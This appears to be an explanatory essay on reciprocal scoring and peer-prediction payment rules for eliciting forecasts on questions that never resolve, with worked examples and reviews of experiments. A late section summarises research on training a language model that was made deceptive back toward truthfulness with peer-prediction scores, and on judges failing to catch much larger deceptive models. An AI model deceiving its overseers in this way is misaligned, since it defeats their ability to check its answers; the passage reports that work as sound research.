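Reciprocal scoring treats a second group's forecasts as the answer to a question. An organizer can collect those forecasts within days, even when the question will never resolve, such as what would have followed if the legislature had passed the licensing law it rejected. In the version that Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast comes to the other team's median.

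Suppose the question is how likely a serious AI incident would have been within three years of the law passing, and team B's median answer is 20%. A member of team A who reported 15% gets a penalty of (0.15 − 0.20)² = 0.0025, while one who reported 40% gets 0.04. Forecasters with smaller penalties win larger prizes. The organizer scores team B against team A's median in the same way. Everyone gets feedback almost at once, even on a question about the year 2100.

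The score is the Brier score with the other team's median forecast in place of the outcome, so forecasters do best by reporting what they expect that median to be. Their report is an honest answer to the original question only if they expect the other team to agree with them. Karger and colleagues argue that they often will, because if both teams consist of accurate forecasters who take the task seriously, the best way to predict the other team's median is to research the question and answer it from the evidence.

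### Three forecasters and one prize

The paper illustrates the danger with three forecasters who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can report 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. If all three give the same number, each wins a prize, and otherwise nobody does. Agreement on any of the three numbers is stable, since anyone who switches alone loses the prize. The organizer can't tell a lazy agreement from a careful one, because the careful answer is what the organizer is trying to learn.

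Now suppose that Anna always works hard, that Bob and Charlie know someone in the group does, though not necessarily who, and that everyone expects careful researchers to arrive at the same number. The three then can't all agree on 0 or 100 million, because Anna will report 500 million. As long as the prize is worth the effort, Bob and Charlie do the modeling too. Karger and colleagues note that the argument also holds for a million forecasters.

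The result holds for a million forecasters only because the prize requires all of them to match. The rule recommended for real tournaments pays by distance from a median, which one person can rarely move. If two teams of twelve each include one Anna and the other eleven on each team report 100 million, both medians are 100 million, so none of the 22 others gains by working harder.

If the target were the other team's average, that lazy agreement would not last, at least in theory. The average would be 133 million, so everyone would do better to report more than 100 million. That would raise the average further, and only 500 million would be stable. The researchers chose the median so that a few wild forecasts wouldn't distort the target, but one person working hard has little effect on it either. To have a reason to work hard, forecasters have to believe that about half of the other team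 is doing so, which makes the choice of participants much more important than the example suggests.

### What the flat prior hides

The paper also has a formal model, adapted from work by the economists Myatt and Wallace. The organizer wants to know a number θ, such as a death toll. Each forecaster spends effort *e*, at a cost *C*(*e*), and receives a piece of evidence θᵢ drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1/*e*, so more effort brings better evidence. The forecaster then reports *f* and receives a payoff of

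−α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*).

Here *f̄* is the average of everyone's reports, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for agreement. The best report is a weighted average of two expectations:

*f* = [α E(θ | θᵢ) + π E(*f̄* | θᵢ)] / (α + π).

If all the others report their own evidence, their reports average out to θ. The forecaster's best guess of both θ and *f̄* is then θᵢ, so that is also the best report. Karger and colleagues conclude that paying people for agreement leads them to report their best estimate of the truth, and that a bigger prize leads them to put in more effort.

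The result depends on an assumption, stated in a footnote, that forecasters consider every value of θ equally likely before they see any evidence. With this flat prior, a forecaster's own evidence is the only clue to what the others will say. Real forecasters have many other clues, since they have all seen the same base rates, published models and news.

Suppose instead that this shared information points to a value μ, and that an honest forecaster would give weight *w* to private evidence and 1 − *w* to μ. Let *b* be the weight that people give their private evidence in their *reports*. The forecaster expects θ to lie a fraction *w* of the way from μ to θᵢ, and expects the average report to go only a fraction *b* of the way from μ to θ. The expected average report is therefore a fraction *bw* of the way from μ to θᵢ. Substituting both expectations into the formula for the best report gives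 *b* = (αw + π*bw*) / (α + π), and solving for *b* gives

*b* = α*w* / (α + π(1 − *w*)).

Suppose published models give an estimate of 200,000 deaths, a forecaster's own analysis gives 300,000, and each deserves half the weight. The honest forecast is then 250,000.

| What the forecaster cares about | Weight on own evidence | Report | Value of better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth only (π = 0) | 1/2 | 250,000 | 1.00 |
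| Truth and agreement equally (π = α) | 1/3 | 233,000 | 0.89 |
| Mostly agreement (π = 9α) | 1/11 | 209,000 | 0.33 |
| Agreement only (α = 0) | 0 | 200,000 | 0 |

The last column shows how much a forecaster gains from a small reduction in uncertainty about θ, compared with someone who cares only about the truth. It equals (α + π*b*)² / (α + π), with α set to 1 in the first three rows. In this example, a bigger prize makes people less willing to seek their own evidence, whereas the flat prior implies the opposite. If private evidence deserves a weight of 0.8, a moderate prize raises this gain, to 1.39 when π = α, but a large enough prize still drives it toward zero.

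Setting *w* = 1 recovers the paper's result, with *b* = 1 for any prize, provided α isn't zero. If α is zero, even the flat prior doesn't guarantee honesty, because everybody could add 50,000 to their evidence before reporting it without losing anything.

In the model, effort produces only evidence that nobody else has. In practice, much research consists of finding things the other team will also find, and reciprocal scoring rewards that. A forecaster who skips the leading epidemiological study will probably mispredict the other team's median. How much of their private evidence forecasters report depends on α, which nobody has measured among skilled forecasters.

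### Rewarding agreement elicits common knowledge

Schemes that pay people to agree generally lose private evidence. *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (Waggoner and Chen, 2013) analyzes "output agreement", meaning any scheme that pays two people more the closer their answers are. The best-known example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture and score points when they type the same word. It has produced labels for more than a hundred million images.

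Waggoner and Chen prove that such schemes can have a stable outcome in which both players give the answer their *common knowledge* supports. Common knowledge covers only what both players know, know that the other knows, and so on. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx. Few partners would be that specific, so the player types "lynx", which is correct but leaves out the player's expert knowledge of the species.

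A more troubling example, adapted from Waggoner and Chen, involves a policy that fails with probability 40%, works modestly with probability 35% and works dramatically with probability 25%. Alice can find out whether it works but not how well. Bob can find out only whether it works dramatically. They win a prize if both say "works" or both say "fails".

If Bob learns that the policy has no dramatic effect, failure is slightly more likely than modest success, so his honest answer is "fails". When Alice learns that the policy works, there is a 58% chance that Bob has seen no dramatic effect and will say "fails", so she says "fails" too. Bob can work this out, so he always says "fails", even when the policy works dramatically and both of them know for certain that it works.

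Reciprocal scoring avoids this trap by asking for probabilities and penalizing squared distance. Alice would start by reporting 100% whenever she knew the policy worked. She would lower her report to 69% after allowing for what Bob would say, then to 62% after allowing for how Bob would adjust to hers, and so on down to 60%. Bob would end at 60% too. Both would have given that probability before learning anything, so the organizer gets a reasonable starting estimate but none of what either of them learned. The formula above gives the same result for α = 0.

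Changing the payment rule does not solve this problem without further assumptions. Waggoner and Chen prove that if payments depend only on the reports, no rule can make honesty strictly the best policy for every possible distribution of evidence. If an expert knows something the others have no information about, the others' reports will be the same whatever the expert has seen. Any given report by the expert then has the same expected payment in every case, so the expert has no strict incentive to report different findings differently. The peer-prediction schemes in the next section avoid this result by adding assumptions about the forecasters' evidence.

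Common knowledge depends on the group, though. Specialists playing the lynx game with other specialists could safely type "Iberian lynx". This is probably the best argument for reciprocal scoring with skilled teams that discuss their evidence, since they may have common knowledge of most of what matters about a well-studied question.

### A test on questions that did resolve

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,284 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Participants forecast ten quantities for June 30, including new COVID-19 cases in New York City, the price of oil and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each, they gave a median estimate and four other percentiles. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, each with five prizes of $100. In one group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters, as measured by what the instructions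 called a Brier score. In the second, they went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters. In the control group, a lottery decided the prizes.

The main measure was the squared error of each person's median estimates, standardized so that lower is better. The typical score was −0.53 in the Brier group, −0.52 in the reciprocal group and −0.34 in the control group. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40), but both clearly beat the control group. The reciprocal group also put in about as much work as the Brier group, typically spending 44 minutes on the survey while the Brier group spent 41. A smaller pilot about a year earlier had also found no significant difference in accuracy.

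These are medians, and the averages favor the Brier group a little more. On average, the reciprocal group improved on the control group by about two thirds as much as the Brier group did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a large loss of accuracy than against a small one.

A secondary measure, which used all five percentiles, did favor the Brier group (−0.61 against −0.51, p = 0.03), but it rewards narrow ranges even when the forecaster is very uncertain. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the true value, and forecasters minimize that sum by entering their best estimate five times. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, so at least part of the Brier group's lead may come from this flaw in the measure.

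The experiment shows that paying ordinary people to match a respected panel can motivate them about as well as paying them for accuracy. But it didn't test two teams predicting each other, because the panel made no predictions about the participants. The researchers scored the panel against real outcomes, although they told participants that panel members would be scored on matching one another. Lehmann considers the design closer to "proxy scoring", in which the organizer scores people against a combined estimate that they may well trust more than their own. Participants who think the panel is nearly always right have little reason to report anything but their best guess, and the researchers told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible.

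Participants also had hardly any private evidence to lose, because everyone got a link to the same historical data for each question and had about five minutes to answer it. The researchers told the control group to respond as they would if a friend had asked for their opinion, so some of the gap between the groups may reflect this casual framing rather than the lack of a prize for accuracy.

### Thirteen COVID policies

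In a second study, in the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring for its intended purpose. They recruited two teams of a dozen people who had done very well in earlier forecasting exercises. Over two weeks, the teams forecast US COVID-19 deaths in 2020, first as things stood and then under each of 13 policies (11 single measures and two packages) taking effect immediately nationwide. Members worked alone for four days before they could see their team's message board. The researchers paid them based on the squared distance between their forecasts and the other team's median.

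The two teams ranked the policies similarly by how many lives they would save in 2020, with a rank correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was 0.85 for the five policies they also assessed for 2021. They agreed less at the 25th and 75th percentiles of their 2020 forecasts, where the correlations were 0.60 and 0.74. In the combined forecasts, a package of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with more than 40,000 deaths prevented, and a $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last.

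Karger and colleagues take this convergence as a sign that the method yields stable estimates. It is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because the organizers were paying the teams to agree and both teams could read the same epidemiological models. In the model above, agreement is perfect when α = 0 and the reports contain no private evidence. The study did not include two more teams paid a flat fee, which might have shown how much of the agreement came from the incentive.

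The researchers also compared the ranking with later studies of similar policies. A study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second to last. But they had rated the stay-at-home order the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The researchers point out that their hypothetical order was much stricter than many of the orders and recommendations US authorities issued, and closer to those in China, Israel and Australia.

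In *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a 2021 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds the forecasters' ranking broadly in line with a leading paper by Brauner and colleagues. He isn't very impressed by the match, since forecasters could have decided that this was the best paper and copied its results. That may be a sensible way to answer the question, but the match would then not be an independent check on the paper.

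The study's forecasts of total deaths without any sudden change in policy could later be checked against actual deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was about 379,000. This was a large miss, but still within the forecasters' typical 95th percentile of 450,000. The forecasts for 2021 were much worse. The median was about 110,000 and the typical 95th percentile was 300,000, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Forecasters can be wrong about the total and still rank policies correctly, and nothing suggests that reciprocal scoring caused the errors. But the errors show that good forecasters who are trying to predict one another can all be badly wrong in the same direction.

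In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 respondents said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven had sometimes deviated from them, by about 15% on average, which the paper calls minimal. But 15% of 280,000 deaths is 42,000, more than the number of lives the forecasters expected any single policy to save. The policy estimates could be distorted much less, because taking the difference between the baseline and policy forecasts mostly cancels any distortion that affects both equally.

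Most of the respondents who gave reasons for misreporting were doing what the payments rewarded. The most common reason, with seven mentions, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Five thought they had spotted patterns in how people would answer, four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

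### Bias, private evidence, laziness and collusion

The researchers anticipated most of these problems and proposed remedies, several of which depend on recruiting the right people. For example, a forecaster who expects the other team to be too optimistic about pandemics scores better by being too optimistic too. The researchers propose using forecasters whose records are so good that nobody has reason to expect a bias. Astral Codex Ten adds that each forecaster must also know that the others know this about everyone's records. In a tournament with many weak forecasters, the strong ones would predict the weak forecasters' answer and give it themselves.

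In their later report on existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock add that the teams must not know each other's starting views. Otherwise a forecaster can skip the research and imitate, say, the China hawks on the other side. Keeping those views hidden may be hard if participants have competed alongside each other for years. Scoblic and colleagues instead proposed making known leanings part of the task. They identified four schools of thought on China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. That tests whether people understand the debate, but an organizer still has to decide which school to believe.

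A bias that everyone sincerely shares is a harder problem, because paying forecasters to match the other team can't penalize an error that both teams make. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that convergence is "no guarantee of truth" and may reflect shared misconceptions. They partly address this with "shadowing", which means asking forecasters to predict both the outcome and the other team's median. Once some outcomes are known, researchers can check how closely the reciprocal forecasts matched them. Karger and his coauthors predict that reciprocal forecasts will lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, because forecasters get feedback in days instead of decades, but they had no data on this yet.

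The remedy for private evidence is large teams that share information freely. Suppose a forecaster has read a useful article in an obscure language and thinks each member of the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding it. The chance that all 50 members of a large team miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the forecaster should take the article into account. With a team of twelve, as in the COVID study, that chance is 28%.

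This argument depends mostly on the independence assumption. If there is a 40% chance that nobody on the other team reads the language, the chance of a miss is at least 40% however large the team is. Some evidence can't be shared, such as unpublished test results that an engineer at an AI company has promised to keep confidential. And even if the other team finds the article, its members will use it in their reports only if they expect the first team to have found it too. Larger teams therefore add to what is common knowledge, but they don't give anyone a reason to report evidence that isn't.

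To counter laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who care about their reputation among teammates, requiring regular, visible contributions to the discussion, and having outside judges award prizes for the best written rationales. In effect, these measures raise α or reward effort directly. They may well encourage honesty more than paying for agreement does, but the prizes rely on the judgment calls that a numerical score was supposed to replace.

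Collusion is the simplest way to cheat. Two friends on opposite teams can agree on a number and skip the research. The proposed defenses are anonymous teams, monitored discussions, and scoring against several other teams or randomly chosen members of them. Astral Codex Ten doubts that these would stop a determined cheater, but notes that people can cheat in any tournament and that most tournaments work well enough anyway. Anonymity also doesn't prevent people from coordinating without talking. If everyone expects the others to copy the best-known published estimate, they can all win by copying it.

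### Tests since 2021

Lehmann's review, last revised in May 2025, lists no test of reciprocal scoring besides the two studies by Karger and colleagues. The closest later evidence is on proxy scoring. According to the review, Atanasov and colleagues (2025) found that forecasts of low-probability events were significantly more accurate under proxy scoring than unrewarded forecasts, and about as accurate as those under Brier scoring. This supports the first study's main finding for questions where outcomes give the least feedback, but Atanasov and colleagues didn't have two teams guess each other's answers.

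Atanasov and colleagues (2023) also tested whether proxy scores of this kind can identify skilled forecasters before the answers are known, by comparing the scores with forecasters' eventual accuracy in two past tournaments. In one tournament the scores predicted accuracy extremely well, and for much of the time better than past track records did. In the other they barely predicted it, and Lehmann notes that the paper doesn't explain the difference. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the people who best predicted others' forecasts in a tournament on existential risk gave lower estimates of extinction risk, but no outcome yet shows whether they were more accurate.

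An older experiment by Court and colleagues (2018) is less encouraging. Participants forecast the box office revenues of Australian films and earned more the closer they came to the median forecast. They did better than random guessing, but much worse than on other questions where their scores depended on actual revenues. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, and it isn't clear how well participants understood the payment rule, so we can't conclude that the incentive caused the gap.

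Lehmann finds the evidence for this family of methods sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. The missing experiment on reciprocal scoring would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could recruit two pairs of skilled teams and give the teams in each pair different evidence about questions that will soon resolve. They could then pay one pair for matching each other and the other for accuracy, and compare how much of the evidence shows up in each pair's forecasts.

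## What do peer-prediction payments guarantee when no answer is known?

Paying people to agree with one another gives them a reason to hide unusual evidence. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to remove that reason. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original version in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). Each person reports only what they saw. The organizer uses that report to calculate how likely another person is to report the same thing, then scores that probability against the other person's actual report.

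In Miller and colleagues' product-rating example, half of all products are good, good products please 85% of buyers, and bad ones please 45%. A buyer who had a bad experience still thinks the next buyer has a 54% chance of a good one, so a payment for matching the next report would tempt the buyer to claim a good experience. Under peer prediction, reporting a bad experience counts as a 54% forecast that the next buyer will be pleased, while reporting a good one counts as a 71% forecast. The buyer believes the chance is 54%, so an honest report has the better expected score.

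### Honest reports and empty ones

Suppose the legislature rejected the licensing law, a serious incident followed, and a sponsor wants to know whether the law would have prevented it. The claim that it would have starts with a probability of 0.5. Several experts each examine a different batch of the developer's records. A batch looks favorable to the claim with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false.

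Favorable evidence raises an expert's probability for the claim from 50% to 72.7%. The chance that a peer also has favorable evidence is then 0.727 × 0.8 + 0.273 × 0.3 = 66.4%. Unfavorable evidence lowers the expert's probability for the claim to 22.2%, and the chance that a peer has favorable evidence is then 41.1%. The organizer makes these calculations, so the experts only have to say "favorable" or "unfavorable".

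Under the Brier score, an expert with favorable evidence expects a loss of 0.664 × 0.336 = 0.223 from reporting it. Saying "unfavorable" adds (0.664 − 0.411)² = 0.064, for a total of 0.287. Honest reporting is therefore a truthful equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying as long as everybody else is honest. But the same payments also support two other equilibria, as the expected losses of this expert show:

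| What everybody else does | Loss from saying "favorable" | Loss from saying "unfavorable" |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 0.223 | 0.287 |
| Always says "favorable" | 0.113 | 0.347 |
| Always says "unfavorable" | 0.440 | 0.169 |

If everyone always says "favorable", nobody gains by deviating, and the loss is about half the loss from honest reporting. This equilibrium is uninformative because the reports are the same whatever the records contain. The experts also don't need to read the records.

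Miller and colleagues show that an organizer can pay for effort by scaling up the scores. In the example, when the others are honest, an expert who says "favorable" without reading the records expects a loss of 0.260, while one who reads them and reports honestly expects 0.232. If reading them takes $50 worth of time, each point of loss must cost the expert about $1,750 to make the work worthwhile. Scaling up the scores doesn't remove the uninformative equilibria, because it also scales up the gain from those.

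To deter collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest picking each expert's peer at random after the reports are in, and hiring an outside evaluator when the pattern of reports looks suspicious. They also show how to fund each expert's payment from another's so that the payments always sum to zero. The group as a whole then can't earn more by colluding, though it can still earn the same without reading anything.

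### Whose starting beliefs?

The organizer needs to know the experts' common prior (the beliefs they shared before seeing any evidence) and how reliable the evidence is. A website with thousands of old ratings can estimate both. A sponsor asking about the licensing law has no comparable data, because nobody has established what effects earlier rejected laws would have had.

If the organizer is wrong about an expert's prior, the payments can reward a false report. Suppose the organizer assumes a prior of 50%, but one expert privately started at 90% and then saw unfavorable records. This expert still gives the claim a 72% probability and expects a peer to say "favorable" with probability 66%. The organizer treats a report of "unfavorable" as a 41% forecast that the peer will say "favorable", and a report of "favorable" as a 66% forecast. The expert therefore expects to earn the most by saying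 "favorable", even though the records were unfavorable. Miller and colleagues propose also asking people for their starting beliefs, preferably before they see the evidence. Asking beforehand could work for experts opening sealed records, but not for people who have been arguing about licensing for years.

Changing the payment formula alone can't solve this. Suppose everyone on one panel starts at 50% and everyone on another starts at 90.3%. An expert with favorable evidence on the first panel and an expert with unfavorable evidence on the second both end up at 72.7%, so they expect the same reports from honest peers. If payments depend only on what people say they saw, the same report is best for both experts, although their honest reports differ. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings established an impossibility result in 2011 for this situation, where the organizer doesn't know the prior and asks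 only for the evidence, as Witkowski and Parkes note in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (2014).

Even when the organizer knows more, these mechanisms have two other limits. Lehmann points out that they can't make honesty the best policy in every case, whatever others do, because every payment depends on other people's reports. And none of them can distinguish honest reports from a coordinated reversal in which everyone reports the opposite of what they saw.

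### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a way to manage without knowing the prior. The "Bayesian truth serum" asks each person for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. In a large group, a person who gives answer *k* scores

ln(*x̄ₖ* / *ȳₖ*) + Σⱼ *x̄ⱼ* ln(*yⱼ* / *x̄ⱼ*).

Here *x̄ₖ* is the share of people who gave answer *k*, *ȳₖ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and *yⱼ* is this person's prediction of the share who gave answer *j*. The first term is positive when the person's answer is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted. The second term rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when they match the actual shares.

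People who share a prior should expect their own answer to be surprisingly common. In the licensing example, experts with favorable evidence predict that 66% of the others have it too, while the rest predict 41%. The group's average prediction falls between the two, so experts with favorable evidence think the average is too low. If the claim is true, 80% answer "favorable" against an average prediction of 60%, and that answer earns ln(0.80/0.60), or about 0.28. If the claim is false, 30% answer "favorable" against an average prediction of 47%, and the answer earns −0.46. An expert with favorable evidence expects an average of 0.08 from the first term by answering "favorable" and −0.37 by answering "unfavorable".

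The uninformative equilibrium remains. Everyone can say "favorable" and predict that everyone else will too, which makes both terms zero. In the example, the two terms also average out to zero for honest experts, even though they have done the reading.

The rule also needs a large group, and how large depends on the prior. Witkowski and Parkes give a case with three people in which someone expects to score −0.45 by being honest and +0.30 by lying about the evidence. Their "robust" version works for three or more people, but only if there are two possible answers. It takes Bob's prediction, moves it up if Alice says "favorable" and down if she says "unfavorable", and scores the result against Carol's report. Alice expects a better score when the adjusted prediction is closer to what she believes, so she wants it moved in the direction her evidence points.

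Neither version removes the need for a common prior. The expert who started at 90% on a panel of people who started at 50% would expect 0.08 from falsely saying "favorable" and −0.36 from answering honestly. This matters for most policy counterfactuals, because people rarely disagree about them only because they have seen different evidence. The experts Tetlock asked about a world without Reagan disagreed along ideological lines. Researchers could use truth-serum data to check whether respondents share a prior, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so. Lehmann adds that published data sets show people often have very different priors.

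Even if every expert reports honestly, the sponsor may not learn the answer. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, consider a case where a true hypothesis and two rival explanations each start with a probability of one third. One expert has ruled out the first rival and another has ruled out the second. Each honestly reports 50%, everyone else reports 33%, and nobody reports the 100% that the two findings together justify. Publishing the answers and asking again may not help. If the experts think both findings come from the same source, they settle on 50%, and if they are unsure how much the findings overlap, they may settle on about 69%. The sponsor needs the findings themselves, which these payments don't elicit.

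### Rules for many similar questions

The "correlated agreement" method of Shnayder and colleagues (2016) makes empty agreement unprofitable by comparing answers across questions. If two answers tend to occur together, people earn a point when they give those answers to the same question and lose a point when they give them to different questions.

Suppose experts review a hundred claims like the one about the licensing law, half of them true. Two honest experts agree 63% of the time on the same claim and 50.5% of the time on two different claims, so their average gain is the difference, 0.125. Experts who always say "favorable" agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they gain nothing. In theory, honesty is then the best-paying equilibrium.

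That result assumes that people base their reports on their own evidence. If they instead all copy a well-known think tank that supports half of the claims, their reports match every time on the same claim and half the time on different claims. This earns them 0.5, four times as much as honesty. Policy questions nearly always have such a source.

Surrogate scoring rules, developed by Yang Liu, Juntao Wang and Yiling Chen, treat a peer's report as a noisy version of the missing outcome and correct for the noise. Let *L₁* be the Brier loss a forecast would receive if the claim were true, and *L₀* the loss if it were false. Let *e₁* be the chance that a peer says "unfavorable" about a true claim, and *e₀* the chance that a peer says "favorable" about a false one. The organizer charges

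- [(1 − *e₀*)*L₁* − *e₁L₀*] / (1 − *e₀* − *e₁*) if the peer says "favorable", and
- [(1 − *e₁*)*L₀* − *e₀L₁*] / (1 − *e₀* − *e₁*) if the peer says "unfavorable".

With the example's error rates of 0.2 and 0.3, these charges are 1.4*L₁* − 0.4*L₀* and 1.6*L₀* − 0.6*L₁*. If the claim is true, the peer says "favorable" 80% of the time and the average charge is *L₁*; if it is false, the average charge is *L₀*. The forecaster's expected score is therefore the same as if the forecast were scored against the true answer.

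All of this depends on knowing the error rates. An organizer can estimate them from how often people agree across many questions, if the rates stay the same, people err independently, and their reports are better than chance. The organizer can't do this with a single counterfactual. If three experts agree about the licensing law, their answers look the same whether they are all right or all wrong. A sponsor could bundle the question with a hundred others, but if those concern unrelated policies, the error rates are unlikely to be the same.

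Choice-matching, which Lehmann considers more intuitive than the truth serum, needs only one unanswerable question, paired with an answerable one. People earn points for their own accuracy on the answerable question and for the accuracy of others who gave the same answer to the unanswerable one. Someone who thinks the licensing law would have worked might expect others who agree to be better at forecasting incidents in a country that has such a law. Answering honestly would tie their score to that group's accuracy.

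It is hard to find a second question that everybody links to the first in the same way. A study in Warsaw paired willingness to pay for solar panels with how much of a budget people would give to reforestation. In the researchers' survey, only 54% of participants thought the two were positively related, and up to 25% thought they were negatively related.

### What people did under these payments

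Lehmann's review covers more than 25 mechanisms and finds that researchers have tested only a few of them on people. Most tests of the truth serum didn't explain the scoring and just told participants that honest answers would earn the most, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". This does have some effect. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who were also told that honesty paid best said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when they had to donate for real. But the statement might have worked equally well with no scoring rule behind it.

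Weaver and Prelec also ran a version without the statement. Participants said which real and invented names they recognized, and saw their truth-serum score after each answer. They claimed to recognize fewer invented names as the survey went on, which is weak evidence that people learn to be honest from the scores alone.

The truth serum performed badly when Zhou and colleagues (2019) used it to score experts' forecasts of long-term energy prices. The experts chose among ranges of price changes. For oil prices in Australia, forecasts of a rise of 11–25% and of 51% or more both earned high scores, while a forecast of 26–50% earned a negative one. No belief about future prices makes the middle range worse than both of its neighbors, so Lehmann concludes that the experts' beliefs violated the rule's assumptions.

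The clearest laboratory case of collusion comes from Gao and colleagues (2014), who had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game over many rounds. Each worker saw the payoffs, received one of two signals, and reported one of two answers. Workers quickly coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more, while a control group paid a flat fee was more truthful. Collusion was easy because the workers could learn from one another over repeated rounds. The flat fee also had an advantage because telling the truth took no effort. It might do worse with a panel of experts who have to do real research.

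Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020), in *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, tested whether daily peer scores keep forecasters working while they wait for an outcome. For seven days in October 2018, 891 online workers forecast 18 events in sports, politics, the economy and entertainment. The researchers divided them among four payment schemes:

| Scheme | Average final score | Score of combined forecast |
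|---|---|---|
| Brier payments after the events | 0.725 | 0.872 |
| Daily correlated-agreement payments | 0.720 | 0.834 |
| Brier payments, plus a daily rank based on correlated agreement | 0.726 | 0.891 |
| Half Brier, half daily correlated agreement | 0.717 | 0.851 |

Higher scores are better, and the last column uses one of the better of eight methods for combining forecasts. Both schemes with daily money led workers to return more often, update more and change their forecasts by larger amounts than Brier payments alone did. Workers who received the daily rank returned less often, although the 75 most active among them updated more than their counterparts in the Brier group.

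The extra activity didn't improve accuracy. The average scores didn't differ significantly, and neither did the best combined forecasts over all questions. On easy questions and on those where news kept arriving, the two schemes that paid daily did significantly worse under some methods of combining forecasts. Mandal and colleagues suspect that daily payments encourage needless updates on questions that call for few.

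They recommend the daily rank for longer forecasts, arguing that more engagement should eventually improve results. Lehmann calls this conjecture dubious, and it does go well beyond what a one-week experiment can show. Lehmann also objects that the workers were scored against people in an earlier tournament rather than against each other. According to the paper, however, the table of which answers count as correlated came from that tournament, but each worker's answers were compared with those of 100 other users.

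Another of Lehmann's criticisms is stronger. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.75, more than the average worker scored under any scheme. The combined forecasts scored above 0.75, so the workers collectively had some insight, but the experiment provides little evidence about skilled forecasters.

Two other experiments are more encouraging. Garcin and Faltings (2014) found that peer prediction elicited forecasts about as accurate as those from prediction markets. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2022) asked people which of two boxes was the "true" one, and let them draw a marble from it if they first did an extra task. People did more of this extra work when their pay depended on other people's answers than when they received a flat fee, but less than when they were paid for picking the right box. Participants were given a full explanation of the payoffs and were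 not told to be honest, so this is a cleaner test of incentives than most.

Peer scores may also help identify good forecasters. Juntao Wang and colleagues (2021) applied five of these rules, including correlated agreement and surrogate scoring, to old tournament data and kept only the forecasts of the top-scoring 10% of people. The combined forecasts of this group were slightly more accurate in many of the data sets. This doesn't show that the rules make people honest, because people made their forecasts before anyone applied the rules.

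### Language models as the respondents

Developers face a similar problem when a model answers questions that its evaluators can't check. They usually have another model judge the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) replaces the judge with a peer-prediction score. A small "expert" model estimates how likely model B is to give its answer, first without seeing model A's answer and then after seeing it. Model A's score is the increase in log probability, so an answer scores well if it helps the expert predict other models' answers.

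In one experiment, training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost in earlier training that made it deceptive, even when the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. A judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, whereas peer prediction still worked when the models were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

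The paper proves that honesty is the best-paying equilibrium if all models share a prior. It also proves an approximate version for models with different priors, if there are enough of them. For example, if there are four possible answers, one answer can change the probability of another by at most a factor of 2.7, and priors differ by no more than that, then about 1,500 participants and as many experts are enough to keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might also be enough, but the training experiment used only four participants, so its success is an empirical result that the second theorem doesn't explain. Qiu and colleagues also measured truthfulness on questions with known answers, not on forecasts or counterfactuals.

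*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted economic theory, describes an attempt to use AI to design a peer-prediction scheme for honest grading. The method's internal reviewer rejected the scheme because the score didn't depend on the grader's own evidence, so giving everyone the same grade paid at least as well as grading honestly.

### Errors that everyone shares

Like reciprocal scoring, peer prediction can't penalize an error that everyone makes, because payments depend only on the reports. Shared errors are a considerable risk among language models trained on much of the same text and among human experts who rely on the same few studies.

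Suppose ten experts say "favorable". If each read a different batch of records, the odds that the claim is true are (0.8/0.3)¹⁰, or about 18,000 to 1. If all ten read the same batch, they have only one piece of evidence, and the probability that the claim is true is 73%. An organizer who wrongly assumes separate batches will be far too confident in the claim.

Suppose one of the ten experts discovers that somebody falsified the batch, and knows that the others will say "favorable". This expert expects to lose 0.347 by saying "unfavorable" but only 0.113 by saying "favorable", so the payments discourage the one report that could correct the mistake.

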